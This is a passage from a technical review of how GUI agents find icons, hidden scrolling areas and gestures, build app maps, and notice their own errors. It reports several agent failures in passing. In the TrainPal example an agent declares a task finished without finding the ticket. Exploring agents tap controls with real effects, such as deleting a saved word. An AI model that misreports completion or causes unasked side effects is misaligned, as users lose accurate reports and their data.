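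Training does not necessarily close the gap between text and icons. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), training a Qwen3.5 model on trajectories through screens made by an image generator raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 72.0% on text and from 16.2% to 32.9% on icons, so the gap widened from 25 points to 39. A larger model may help more with icons than with text. In *Seg2Click* (2026), increasing the model's size from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters, with the same training, raised accuracy by 16.7 points on icons and 10.9 points overall, which implies a gain of only about 7 points on text. Accuracy improved most on very small targets.

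Scores from different papers are harder to compare than scores within one row. *GroundAnything* reports 49.1% overall for the untrained Qwen3.5 model, while *AutoGUIWorld* reports 31.7%. One possible cause is the required answer format. Fu and colleagues found that the same model's clicking accuracy could change by 30 to 50 points depending on whether it gave the position in pixels, as fractions of the screen or in some other format.

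Professional software is also hard, because its toolbars are crowded and many of its symbols are rare. On ScreenSpot-V2, however, which covers ordinary phone, desktop and web interfaces, GPT-6 Astra correctly located 95.3% of phone icons and 98.6% of desktop icons, compared with 99.0% of text on both. A leading model therefore makes few errors when finding a described icon in a mainstream app.

### Why the same symbol can mean different things

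An exploring agent has no such description. Nobody tells it to click "Chip planner", so it has to predict what a symbol does from its appearance. Conventions help only partly, because some symbols have several usual meanings. *SecAgent* (2026) includes a table of these meanings for a model that writes training instructions. In the table, a heart can mean like, favourite or bookmark, and a clock can mean alarm, reminder or history.

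An icon's meaning varies because the symbol usually expresses only part of a command, such as "add", and the rest depends on the screen. *HATS* (2026), a paper on training data for agents, gives the example of a "+" button that creates a folder in one place and adds a contact in another. The mode matters too, since a Save button may behave differently depending on whether the user is editing an item or creating one.

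*AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tests models on controls that look alike but have different functions. In some questions, the model must find the control for a given function without a description of its appearance. In others, it must predict what operating a marked control will do, and some of the wrong answers describe what its look-alikes do. The models repeatedly chose these wrong answers. Open models such as Qwen3-VL were better at finding controls, while commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were better at predicting what they do. The two skills therefore seem partly separate, although the models tested date from 2025.

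The benchmark also asks models to find larger areas of the screen, either from a description or from the function alone. UGround, a model that specialises in grounding, was 88.5% accurate with descriptions but only 64.7% accurate with the function alone. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 92.3% to 84.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Grounding scores based on descriptions may therefore overstate how well a specialised model will do when it has to explore for itself.

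Some systems use an icon's surroundings to work out what it does. The phone agent in *UIAnchor* (2026) looks for text within 60 pixels of the icon and, if the text is informative, treats it as the label. Otherwise, a small vision model guesses the function from the icon and the area around it. The text rule takes little compute, but in a crowded toolbar the nearest word could easily belong to the neighbouring button. When the model has to guess, the surest way to find out what the icon does is to tap it and look at the next screen.

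### Controls beyond the edge of the screen

To find a control that is not on the screen, an agent has to suspect that it exists, then choose which area to scroll and in which direction. Zooming and better knowledge of symbols cannot help. *Chart the Invisible* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the CUA-Recovery team) measured how often agents do this, using 218 situations from 55 Android apps (36 Chinese and 19 English). In 192 of these situations, the agent had to swipe to reach the control. In the other 26, the control was visible and the agent only had to click it.

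The test covered seven agents. Two ran on general models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, and five were specialised: GUI-Owl, UI-TARS, GUI-G², UI-Venus 1.5 and MAI-UI. Each received one screenshot and a description of the control, and had to give the next action. A swipe counted as correct if its position and direction were right, regardless of its length.

On average, the agents were correct in 90.1% of the click cases and 42.9% of the swipe cases. Three of them made no mistakes on clicks but got only 35% to 42% of the swipes right. GPT-5.4 did best on swipes, at about 49%. In 83.7% of the failed swipe cases, the agent clicked a visible but wrong control. Choosing the wrong area or direction was much less common.

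Hu and colleagues describe this as greedy interaction, in which the agent picks whichever visible control seems most likely to advance the task. This works well when the right control is on the screen, but otherwise an agent that compares only visible options will often choose one whose label is loosely related to the goal.

The 90.1% is imprecise because there are only 26 click cases. Each case changes an agent's score by almost 4 points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of about 11%. UI-TARS also lowers the average, with only 13 correct clicks, while the other six agents average almost 97%. None of this could plausibly explain a gap of 47 points. The small sample is a bigger problem for measuring the opposite error, how often agents scroll when they should click.

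The test also stops after one action. In a real task, an agent that clicks the wrong control can go back and try scrolling, so a 57% failure rate on single swipes does not mean that 57% of tasks fail. The agent will still often spend steps on detours, and a tight step limit leaves room for only a few.

### Direction and partly visible controls

Agents got 57.4% of vertical swipes correct, but only 25.3% of horizontal ones. Lists usually scroll vertically, so agents have the most reason to expect that movement. When a row of categories continues past the right edge of the screen, the visible part is easier to mistake for the complete set.

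More surprisingly, agents did better when the control was fully hidden (47.2%) than when part of it was visible (36.8%). Half a button at the edge of the screen would seem to be a strong hint that there is more to see. The averages below, calculated from each agent's results, show where the difference arises. The numbers of cases were calculated from the percentages.

| Swipe needed | Control partly visible | Control fully hidden |
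|---|---|---|
| Vertical, whole screen | 62.6% (21 cases) | 62.6% (34 cases) |
| Vertical, part of the screen | 43.5% (21 cases) | 57.6% (29 cases) |
| Horizontal, whole screen | 13.5% (17 cases) | 17.6% (17 cases) |
| Horizontal, part of the screen | 23.1% (21 cases) | 37.1% (32 cases) |

Visibility makes no difference when the whole page scrolls vertically. Almost all of the effect comes from smaller scrolling areas, such as a row of cards, where agents do about 14 points worse in both directions when a control is partly visible. This is probably because the visible piece gives the agent something to click, while an agent that sees none of the control is more likely to realise that it needs to look elsewhere.

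Part of the effect may come from the scoring. Hu and colleagues count a control as partly visible when between 25% and 75% of its area shows, and as fully hidden when less than 25% shows. They score a swipe as the correct answer in both cases. But in many apps a tap on the visible part of a button works, so some taps scored as errors might have worked on a real phone. Each group also contains only 17 to 34 cases, and the partly visible and fully hidden cases involve different controls.

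### Hagasu: marking the areas that scroll

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues built Hagasu, a model that marks the scrolling areas in a screenshot. They collected 667 screenshots from 49 apps. Android supplied a rough list of scrolling areas for each screenshot, two people corrected the list independently, and a third settled disagreements. The team used 540 of the screenshots to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, first to recognise what scrolling areas look like and then to connect that appearance with swiping. They showed it screens with several scrolling areas more often, because it tended to miss the smaller areas.

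Hagasu works alongside an existing agent and leaves that agent's own model unchanged:

1. The agent takes a screenshot, and Hagasu returns the coordinates of the areas that it expects to scroll.
2. The software draws numbered boxes around these areas on the screenshot.
3. It adds a sentence to the agent's prompt explaining that the boxes mark predicted scrollable regions.
4. The agent reads the marked screenshot with the task and its history, and chooses any action it likes.
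5. After the action, the agent takes a new screenshot and the process repeats.

On 67 test screenshots, Hagasu found 78.5% of the scrolling areas, compared with 29.2% for the same model before training. But nearly a third of the areas it marked did not match a real one, and it got the complete set right on only 43.3% of screens.

Hu and colleagues then gave nine models the individual steps of 60 recorded tasks, with and without the boxes. With the boxes, the models chose to swipe on 53.9% of the steps that called for a swipe, up from 46.0%, and to click on 93.5% of the steps that called for a click, down from 95.2%. All nine models improved on the swipe steps, but even the best, Qwen3.8-27B, swiped on only two thirds of them.

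When people instead of Hagasu drew the boxes, the models did no better, at 52.6%. Knowing exactly which areas scroll is evidently not enough, because the agent still has to doubt that the visible options include the right one. Much of the benefit may also come from the added sentence reminding the agent that it can scroll, and not from the location of the boxes. The paper does not include a test with the sentence but no boxes, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

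### What Hagasu does for whole tasks

Three agents attempted 18 complete tasks on a real phone three times each, with and without Hagasu. Mean success rose from 64.8% without Hagasu to 82.7% with it. The paper's abstract attributes this rise to nine agents, but only three took part.

| Agent's model | Success without Hagasu | Success with Hagasu | Time per task without | Time per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
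| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.4% | 88.9% | 86 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74.1% | 88.9% | 89 seconds | 122 seconds |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 70.4% | 97 seconds | 168 seconds |

All three agents improved by at least 14 points, so the gain on these tasks is probably real. The agents succeeded in 134 of 162 attempts with Hagasu and in 105 without it. But these attempts cover only 18 tasks, all of which require a swipe to reveal something. Hu and colleagues also picked the three models that had swiped most reliably with Hagasu in the earlier test. The result therefore shows how much the boxes help when hidden content is the main obstacle, and they would help less on an average task.

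On tasks that need no scrolling, the boxes could do harm. An agent that clicks in 95.2% of the steps that need a click gets through five such steps in a row 78% of the time. At 93.5%, the figure falls to about 72%. This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that every needless swipe ends the task in failure, when the agent can usually carry on afterwards. But the effect is larger for some models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which clicked 8 percentage points less often in steps that needed a click.

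Wrong boxes can also mislead an agent. In the travel app TrainPal, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B had to find a ticket called KORAIL PASS. Without Hagasu, it scrolled down the page, found a "View more" button and reached the full catalogue. With Hagasu, it saw a box around a horizontal row of passes but none around the page. It swiped to the end of that row, kept swiping when nothing changed, and then declared the task finished without having found the ticket.

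Neither the single-swipe test nor the tests of Hagasu included a Claude model or GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest current agents may be better at looking for hidden content.

### Gestures with no visible sign

A page that scrolls often shows some sign of it, such as a button cut off at the edge, but a control that responds to a long press may show none. In YouTube's video player, a tap brings up the controls, a double tap skips forward or back, and a long press plays the video at double speed, all on the same part of the picture. *GhostUI* (Kweon, Park and colleagues, 2026) collects such hidden gestures from 81 popular Android apps.

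The researchers built a tool that opened the main screens of each app and tried six types of gesture (tap, double tap, long press, horizontal swipe, vertical scroll and pinch) on the elements it found. The tool took screenshots before and after each gesture, and also during long presses and pinches. It recorded the 8,312 interactions that changed something. Five of the researchers then checked whether each interaction worked properly and whether anything on the screen hinted at it. For example, they excluded a scroll if a scroll bar or cut-off content suggested it. They kept 1,970 interactions, or 23.7%. Their agreement was very high on a sample of 242 that all five judged independently.

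| Gesture | Share of the hidden interactions | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | 30.3% | Opening or switching something by tapping a picture or blank space |
| Horizontal swipe | 26.0% | Moving between types of content, managing conversations |
| Long press | 19.3% | Opening a hidden menu, selecting items |
| Double tap | 9.5% | Liking a post, zooming in on a map |
| Pinch | 8.9% | Inspecting photos and maps |
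| Vertical scroll | 6.0% | Revealing extended menus or recommendations |

The shares do not measure how often a user's task depends on a hidden gesture. Many of these gestures are shortcuts to functions that also have a visible button, but others are the only way to reach a function. According to Kweon and colleagues, Instagram users on Android typically cannot delete a direct message without a long press.

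An agent can't make up for this by trying everything. The tool had nine gestures, counting each direction separately, so trying them all on a screen with 20 elements would take 180 attempts. MobileBench-OL allows twelve steps for the whole Bilibili task. Trying gestures at random can also change things the user cares about. For example, swiping a message in Gmail archives it. Many agents couldn't try every gesture anyway, since none of the mobile agents that Kweon and colleagues reviewed could double-tap or pinch, and only five could long-press.

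### Teaching a model to expect hidden gestures

Kweon and colleagues used the collection to train and test two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They trained on 56 apps and tested on the other 25, so the models could not rely on memorising how an app behaves. In the main test, a model received a task, such as sending a voice message in a chat, along with a screenshot, a text description of the screen's structure, some information about the app and a list of typical uses for each gesture. It then had to name the gesture and the area to apply it to.

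| Model | Correct gesture, before training | Correct gesture, after training | Overlap with the right area, before | Overlap with the right area, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 65.6% | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 40.5% | 19.5% | 22.8% |

Before training, GPT-4o usually tapped even when the correct action was a different gesture. It tapped in 91% of cases that required a double tap, 64% that required a swipe and 56% that required a long press. This resembles the preference for clicking visible controls that Hu and colleagues found. Both may come from existing training data, which Kweon and colleagues say mostly record people tapping and scrolling where there is a visible cue.

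Training reduced the bias but did not remove it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 40% to 75% on long presses, from 22% to 72% on swipes and from zero to 36% on double taps. Its accuracy fell on gestures it had handled well, from 97% to 80% on taps and from 75% to 55% on pinches. Every test case involves a hidden gesture, so the test cannot show whether the trained model would also start to long-press ordinary buttons.

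The list of typical uses seems to have helped a good deal. Without it, GPT-4o improved only from 48.2% to 57.3%. Kweon and colleagues derived the list from the tasks in their dataset, apparently including those from the 25 test apps, so it may have given the models help they would not have with a new app. Locating the gesture depended almost entirely on the description of the screen's structure. Without it, GPT-4o's overlap with the right area was under 5% even after training. The area that responds to a gesture is often a whole container with blank space around the text, and a screenshot does not show where it ends.

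In a separate test, the models predicted what the screen would show after a given gesture. Training improved the predictions for every gesture except the double tap, whose effects vary most from app to app. GPT-4o wrote the reference descriptions and was also one of the models tested, so its absolute scores may be somewhat too high.

Both models are old, and newer ones may follow more of these conventions without special training. The tests were also easier than exploring an app, because every task had a hidden gesture as its answer and the screenshot already showed the right screen. An agent in a live app has to decide whether to try a long press on the current screen or look for a button elsewhere in the app.

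## Inferring where a function sits in an app

When the open screen does not show the control for a function, the agent has to guess which visible entry leads to it. It can rely on general conventions, such as account settings being reached through the profile picture. It can also use what it has learned about this app, either earlier in the task or by practising in advance.

Conventions can mislead an agent when an app's designers depart from them, because the agent may look for a function the app doesn't have. *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that Amazon and Temu both have a shopping cart, while the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo has none and sells each item separately.

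Xie and colleagues also measured how much a model learns from seeing what a control does. They asked four models to name the functions of 500 controls from 43 phone apps. When shown only the screen before the tap, the models were wrong 15.2% to 22.8% of the time. When also shown the screen after the tap, they were wrong 11.2% to 19.8% of the time, and no model improved by more than 5 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring, which required an answer to contain at least half of the experts' keywords. All four models are also now old. Still, opening a screen evidently does not guarantee that the agent understands it.

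### Updating a guess

Suppose an agent has to find customer service in an unfamiliar app. Going by convention, it gives Settings a 60% chance, Help 30% and Customization 10%. It opens Settings and does not see customer service. How much this should change its estimate depends on how thoroughly it looked. If q is the chance that it would have seen the entry had it been there, Bayes' rule gives

P(Settings | not seen) = 0.6(1 − q) / [0.6(1 − q) + 0.4]

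| Place | Before looking | After seeing half of Settings (q = 50%) | After scrolling through Settings (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 60% | 43% | 13% |
| Help | 30% | 43% | 65% |
| Customization | 10% | 14% | 22% |

After seeing half the page, the agent has no reason to prefer Help to the rest of Settings. Once it has scrolled through the whole page, Help is five times as likely. Agents that click when they should scroll therefore learn less from each screen they open. Language models do not normally do this calculation, but they need to consider the same factors to guess well.

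### How people follow labels

Franzke (1995), in *Turning Research into Practice*, studied the same problem in people by testing Polson and Lewis's theory of how people explore an interface. In this theory, a person forms a goal, looks for a control whose label matches it, uses the control, and judges from the result whether they are closer to the goal. The search can fail if the goal is unsuitable, the label is a poor match, the person does not know how to operate the control, or the result is misleading.

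Franzke studied 72 Macintosh users who had never used graphing software. Each made and edited a graph in one of four interfaces, following instructions that described the finished graph but not how to produce it. Franzke rated how far each label's meaning was from the goal, on a scale from 0 to 3. For making a graph, "graph" scored 0, "chart" 1, "drawing tools" 2 and "file" 3.

People took longer when the label matched the goal less closely, especially on crowded screens. When the label matched closely, the number of other objects made no difference. On a second, similar task, the average time fell from about fifteen minutes to seven, and labels mattered much less because people relied partly on their knowledge of the program instead of searching for matching words. Most of this benefit remained after a week.

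Other researchers call this strategy label-following. Rieman (1996), in *A Field Study of Exploratory Learning Strategies*, describes it as using controls whose labels match or resemble words in the task. He also studied how people learn software at work, through interviews and one-week diaries kept by 14 computer users. They often explored to get a task done, but many also needed a manual or a colleague, much as an agent may look up a tutorial. They rarely explored without a task in mind, which most considered inefficient.

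Pirolli and Card's theory of information foraging, also from the 1990s, adds the idea of information scent. People estimate what lies behind a link from its wording, its picture and the text around it. They follow the most promising cues and go elsewhere when the cues weaken. Scent can be strong even when no words match. For example, given the task "turn the app off after 15 minutes", many people would look for the timer under "Settings".

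### How far agents resemble people

In some failures, agents appear to be following labels. In the scrolling tests by Hu, Liu and colleagues, agents that should have swiped usually clicked a visible control instead, often one loosely related to the goal. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the currency setting in the travel app Booking.com. The setting was under "Payment details", but the agent used up its steps searching under "Preferences", a mistake a person could easily make.

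But these failures do not show how the agent chose. It may have matched words, or it may have learned in training that apps usually keep currency under preferences. A direct test would rename one menu entry, leave the rest of the screen unchanged, and check whether the agent's choice changes. It would also vary the number of entries to see whether a good label reduces the effect of clutter on agents, as it did for Franzke's participants. Neither of these agent studies varied labels or clutter in this way, so the resemblance to people is plausible but unproven.

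### Building a map before the task

An agent that explores an app in advance can depend less on labels. *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this approach on phones. Its agent tried out an app's controls, wrote notes on what each one did, and then solved 73.3% of 45 tasks, compared with 48.9% without notes.

Later systems often store what they find as a transition graph, a map in which screens are nodes and actions are the links between them. To build one, the explorer repeats a short procedure:

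1. It records the open screen and lists the controls on it.
2. It uses a control that it has not yet tried there.
3. It compares the resulting screen with those already in the graph and adds a new node if none matches.
4. It stores the link, which consists of the starting screen, the action and the resulting screen.
5. It returns to a screen with untried controls.

*UI-KOBE* (2026) describes an explorer that takes one action at a time, so that a failure is easy to trace. Some actions change a setting but keep the app on the same screen. The explorer stores these as links from the screen back to itself, with a summary of what changed.

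Explorers also need to decide which controls to try. The explorer in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) starts with navigation and functional areas, tries only a few items in repetitive content such as a feed, and skips the advertisements it recognises. *SEE* (2026) uses its map to produce training data, and its explorer backs out of a deep screen that yields no useful new links.

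A person can also do the exploring. *GUI-Xplore* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from a video of an earlier exploration of the app and reports a 10% improvement over existing methods in unfamiliar environments.

When a task arrives, the agent finds its current screen in the graph and looks for a path to the goal. The system in *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026) tries out action sequences on the stored graph, using a model that estimates which are promising. It can rule out a bad route without tapping anything on the phone.

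### A map of six screens

Consider an imagined video app with six screens: Home, Video, Profile, Settings, Help and Support chat. The explorer has found these links, along with the back button on every screen except Home:

| From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Tap a video | Video |
| Home | Tap the profile picture | Profile |
| Profile | Tap the gear icon | Settings |
| Profile | Tap "Help" | Help |
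| Help | Tap "Contact us" | Support chat |

To contact support from Home, the agent must tap the profile picture, then "Help", then "Contact us". It can read this route from the graph even though nothing on Home refers to support.

Suppose that Settings and Help are both plain white lists, and the explorer mistakes them for one screen. In its graph, the gear icon and the "Help" entry both lead to that screen, which has a "Contact us" button, so the graph contains a second three-tap route, through the gear icon, that does not exist in the app. An agent that picks between the two routes at random will fail half the time. Checking its position on the map will not help, because the same comparison will again match Settings to the merged node. The explorer may also leave Settings largely untested if it treats the screen as already visited.

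The opposite error is to treat one screen as several. Home shows different videos on each visit, so an explorer that compares screenshots too strictly will store a new copy of Home every time it returns. If it always starts with the first untried control, it will tap the first video each time and never reach the profile picture. Even if it finds Profile, the next task will start on a Home page with new videos. That page matches none of the stored copies, so the agent can't find its starting point on the map.

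With a single similarity threshold, a stricter setting merges fewer different screens but splits more screens into duplicates. *UI-KOBE* uses two checks. A model first describes the page in words, and the system finds the stored description closest in meaning. If the match is close enough, the system compares the two screenshots before treating the pages as the same screen. Descriptions should be less sensitive to changing videos, and the screenshot check guards against merging different screens. That check probably does little to prevent splitting, since it runs only after the descriptions match.

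Even an agent that matches screens perfectly may be unable to predict what an action will do, because a screen shows only part of the app's state. Tapping "Checkout" may open a payment page if the basket has items in it and show an error message if it is empty. If the two starting screens look alike, the graph has one node for both, and the same action has two possible results. The agent can store both results, but it needs to know whether the basket is empty to predict which will occur.

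### How much of an app explorers find

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) introduces UIExplore-Bench, which measures exploration separately from task success. The benchmark uses a private copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store code and manage projects. Each explorer gets 2,000 actions and no task.

The benchmark has three levels. At the Abundant level, the explorer is logged in and the site is full of projects. At the Moderate level, the explorer is logged in but the site has no projects. At the Sparse level, the site has no projects or users, and the explorer starts logged out, so it has to create an account to see most of the site.

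The main measure counts the distinct functions that an explorer has observed after T actions:

UFO = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F_T|

Fₜ is the set of functions revealed at step t, and the bars mean the number of items in the combined set. All links to individual projects count as one function, so opening a hundred projects adds little to the total. Nica and colleagues divide the result by the average number of functions three people found in an hour at the Abundant level. A separate measure is the number of distinct functions the explorer actually used, divided by its number of actions.

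Their own explorer, UIExplore-AlGo, looks for novelty. GPT-4o describes the current page and proposes larger actions, such as "create project". It also predicts the page each action would lead to. The software then calculates

novelty(a) = 1 − max cos(fₐ, r)

where fₐ represents the predicted page in numbers, and r runs over the descriptions of pages already seen. The cosine is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same, so an action that seems to lead somewhere familiar scores close to zero. The explorer also checks whether the action resembles earlier ones. It keeps the most novel options, and GPT-4o picks the one most likely to open up new areas. A Claude model carries out the clicks and typing. After several such actions, the explorer jumps by web address to another promising page.

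Breadth-first search visits all nearby pages before moving deeper, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can. The table shows results for explorers that could read the page's code. The "informed random" explorer chooses randomly between clicking an element that responds to clicks, scrolling, and going back.

| Explorer | Abundant | Moderate | Sparse | Average | Functions used per 100 actions |
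|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 15.7% | 21.3% | 2.4% | 13.2% | 2.0 |
| Random | 44.1% | 17.4% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 5.7 |
| Informed random | 70.9% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 33.7% | 9.8 |
| Breadth-first | 89.5% | 30.5% | 5.8% | 41.9% | 8.7 |
| UIExplore-AlGo | 80.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.2% | 30.1 |

Breadth-first search scores highest at the Abundant level, where many functions are only a few links away. Depth-first search got stuck in GitLab's large help section. UIExplore-AlGo does far better at the other two levels, and its score hardly depends on how much content the site already has.

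The novelty rule probably accounts for only a small part of that lead. Breadth-first and depth-first search only followed links, and the random explorers could only click, scroll and go back. None could fill in a form, so they could not register a user or create a project.

Tests with screenshots alone at the Moderate level support this explanation. UIExplore-AlGo scored 60.1% in them, compared with 25.8% for a version of an earlier explorer, GUI-Bee, that also could not type. When Nica and colleagues removed the novelty and importance rankings, the score fell by about 10% and was still roughly twice GUI-Bee's. But in one of three runs with the rankings, the explorer did no better than GUI-Bee because it failed to create a project. After it had made three incomplete attempts, the novelty rule steered it away from trying again.

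Most of the other scores come from a single run, and GitLab is only one application. The count is also weak evidence of understanding. In the version with access to the page's code, a function counts as observed even if it is not visible on screen. Nica and colleagues did not test whether explorers with higher scores later complete more tasks.

### Whether stored knowledge helps with tasks

GUI-explorer does test this. It first reads the list of screens that developers declare in an Android app's files, which might include a driving mode or a page for restoring backups. GPT-4o uses the list and the current screenshot to propose tasks that would reach those screens, and then attempts them. When Xie and colleagues tested two apps, the success rate was 33.3% with the list, 22.2% without it, and 16.7% without any exploration. These percentages match 6, 4 and 3 successes in 18 tasks, so the differences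 amount to only a few tasks.

After each action that changes the screen, the system stores a cropped picture of the control and a sentence describing its effect, such as opening the search history. If a control that looks the same later has a different effect, the system adds the new description to the existing entry. Exploring 46 apps produced over 1,300 entries, or roughly 28 per app.

During a task, the agent looks up notes on every control on the screen by the control's appearance. A model compares the retrieved notes in pairs to rank them by usefulness for the task, and the agent receives the ranked notes with the screenshot.

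GUI-explorer succeeded on 53.7% of difficult tasks from the phone benchmark SPA-Bench with notes from exploring the apps, and on about 41.5% without them. Notes from a different benchmark's apps raised the score by 4.3 points, about a third of the full 12.2-point gain. So some of what the agent learned was general convention, but most was specific to the apps. GUI-explorer also beat M3A, an earlier agent based on the same model, by 11.7 points, although the lead is given as 28.1 points in the paper's text.

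The failure in Booking.com suggests a weakness in this kind of storage. An entry describes the immediate result of a tap, such as a button opening "Payment details", but may not mention the currency setting inside. A transition graph could link the button to that setting if the explorer had opened the page and recorded its contents.

More recent results are less favourable. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) gave an agent skill files it had written from earlier exploration. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model, the agent solved 71.4% of 335 tasks with the files and 74.7% without them. Scores with the files varied by about 3 points between runs, so the files may not have hurt performance, but there is no sign that they helped.

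The same paper reports 79.2% for an agent that can also call small programs to read and change an app's data directly. These programs also cut the average number of steps from 8.1 to 6.5. A model writes and tests them, and the agent chooses among them by name and description. The results are weak evidence for exploration because the programs depend on documents in which human experts explain how each app stores its data. The programs also bypass the menus, so the agent no longer has to find the function on the screen.

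*SkillDroid* (2026) reports a large gain from storing whole action sequences. After completing a task, the agent saves the steps as a template with blanks for details such as names, and can replay them without calling a language model. It succeeded in 85.3% of 150 rounds, 23 percentage points more than an agent without memory, and all 79 replays worked.

But the 150 rounds covered only 15 types of task, so the test mainly shows the value of remembering a route after finding it once. The agent without memory also declined from 80% to 44% during the test. Having no memory can't explain a decline, so the later rounds were probably harder or the state of the phone had changed. This may account for part of the difference.

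| System | What it stores | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent, 2023 | Notes on what controls do | 48.9% | 73.3% |
| GUI-explorer, 2025 | Pictures of controls and their effects | about 41.5% | 53.7% |
| Skill files, 2026 | Written instructions | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| SkillDroid, 2026 | Action sequences to replay | about 62% | 85.3% |

In the first three rows, the benefit shrinks as the models get newer. This fits the tutorial results of Nguyen and colleagues, in which a strong model gained little on everyday software and much more on scientific programs. But the systems and tasks differ too much to establish a trend. The quality of the notes may also matter. In AppAgent's test, notes written by people raised the success rate to 95.6%, compared with 73.3% for the agent's own notes. Exploring in advance seems most worthwhile for software the model does not already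 know, or for tasks that recur often.

### The costs of exploring first

A complete map takes a long time to build. An app with 50 screens and 20 controls on each requires 1,000 trial actions, and usually at least as many to go back. At ten seconds per action, those 2,000 actions take about five and a half hours. If the map then saves four actions per task, the agent has to complete 500 tasks to save as many actions as it took to build the map. Building a map is more worthwhile if many users share it, an advantage that Rieman's office workers did not have.

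Using stored knowledge can also be slow. GUI-explorer took an average of 66 seconds per step, including about 36 seconds to find and rank notes. A twelve-step task would take about 13 minutes, compared with about 6 without the notes search. Ready-made programs avoid much of this delay. Bai and colleagues cite ActionEngine, which turns its map of the interface into programs and cut costs from $0.71 to $0.06 and running time from 238 to 118 seconds.

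Maps also go out of date. Amazon's shopping app had 30 releases in 2024, or about one every twelve days. Most updates probably change little that a user would notice, but the changes add up. If each update breaks a random 2% of the links, a four-link route has a 92% chance of still working after one update and a 45% chance after ten.

The effect of a change to an app depends on what the agent stored. If designers redraw an icon, GUI-explorer may no longer find its entry for that icon and has to guess as before. The old entry is misleading if the icon stays the same but its function changes. The agent in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) carries a plan, a list of alternative ways to find controls, and instructions for handling interruptions. It is prompted to follow its own judgement when the plan is wrong or out of date, and it may rewrite the plan between steps, but this works only if it notices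 that the plan no longer fits the app.

Trying controls can also have real effects. One of GUI-explorer's example goals for exploring a music app is to share the user's most played song on Instagram. Restoring the phone to an earlier state would not remove that post. A smaller mistake occurred during a task in a dictionary app, when the agent did not recognise that a filled icon meant a word was already saved and tapped it, removing the word from the saved list.

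Researchers can avoid most of this harm in a sandbox. UIExplore-Bench blocks external websites and file uploads, and prevents logging out at the two levels where the explorer starts logged in. For an ordinary app, developers could use a test account, but an empty account hides functions that appear only when there is content. On GitLab, breadth-first search found 2,132 functions when the site was full of projects and 726 after Nica and colleagues deleted the projects.

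## Noticing that something has gone wrong

An agent can only correct a mistake that it notices, whether it navigates by convention, from a map or by guessing. An agent looking for customer service in a phone menu may see within a tap or two that it isn't there, but a mistake in a long desktop task can leave no visible trace for dozens of steps. Researchers now place agents in the middle of failed attempts to measure whether they notice that something is wrong.

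### Why an error can stay invisible

A wrong screen can look like the right one. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maps app in which the page for setting up directions resembles the page that shows the route, although the agent needs to do different things on each. In a more serious case from CUA-Recovery, the model Qwen3.5-35B had to create five events in a shared web calendar but created them in the desktop's own Calendar program instead. The events appeared on the screen as expected, but the shared calendar stayed empty and nobody received an invitation.

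Some changes do not appear on the screen. An agent that tidies a folder may finish the job but silently overwrite files the user wanted to keep (*Lost in Recovery*, 2026). In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to save processor statistics to a file on the desktop. It ran a valid command from the wrong folder, so the file ended up in the user's home directory.

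Evidence can also drop out of the agent's context, as in the Sweetgreen order described earlier. If an agent misreads a number and types it into a form, it may later have to reopen the source page to find the mistake, but the form gives it little reason to.

Sometimes the software between the model and the screen is at fault. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures to observations that did not match the live interface. AppAgent, for example, tried to tap element 70 on a screen where it had detected only 66 elements. In other cases, the software accepted a task as complete without any evidence from the interface that it was.

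An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even when the evidence is visible. The GUI agent failures listed in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) include misreading the screen and assuming that a failed action succeeded. Hu and colleagues recorded an extreme case in which the agent EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command into a terminal, but the text never arrived. The terminal showed an empty prompt, yet the agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of steps.

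### How long errors stay hidden

The error horizon is the number of steps between the root-cause step and the first visible sign of the error. In the Sweetgreen order, it was 40 steps. Across the failures that Hu and colleagues annotated, the median was 17 steps, and 78.1% of errors took at least three steps to surface. By contrast, the inserted errors in GUI-Reflection are visible as soon as they happen.

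The median of 17 needs careful interpretation because in 60.0% of the failures that surfaced during the recording, the evidence first appeared at the final step. For these failures, the horizon is the number of steps the agent continued after its mistake, so it would have been shorter if the agent had given up sooner. Annotators also labelled 12.7% of root causes as running out of steps, which almost by definition becomes clear only at the end.

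### How a takeover test works

An ordinary success rate cannot measure whether agents notice their errors. A failed attempt may contain an error that the agent missed, or one that it noticed and could not repair. A takeover test separates these by starting from a known mistake:

1. Researchers collect failed attempts and mark the root-cause step in each. Hu and colleagues define this as the earliest action that the agent never undid and before which the task could still be completed.
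2. They correct any unrelated mistakes before that step, so that the recording contains only one error.
3. They restore the computer to its starting state and replay the recorded actions, up to the root-cause step and then a chosen number of steps beyond it. This number is the error depth.
4. They check that the replayed state matches the recorded one. Automatic updates and notifications could make the two differ, so the researchers switch these off.
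5. They convert the recorded history into the format that the tested agent normally uses, and let the agent continue without telling it that anything is wrong.
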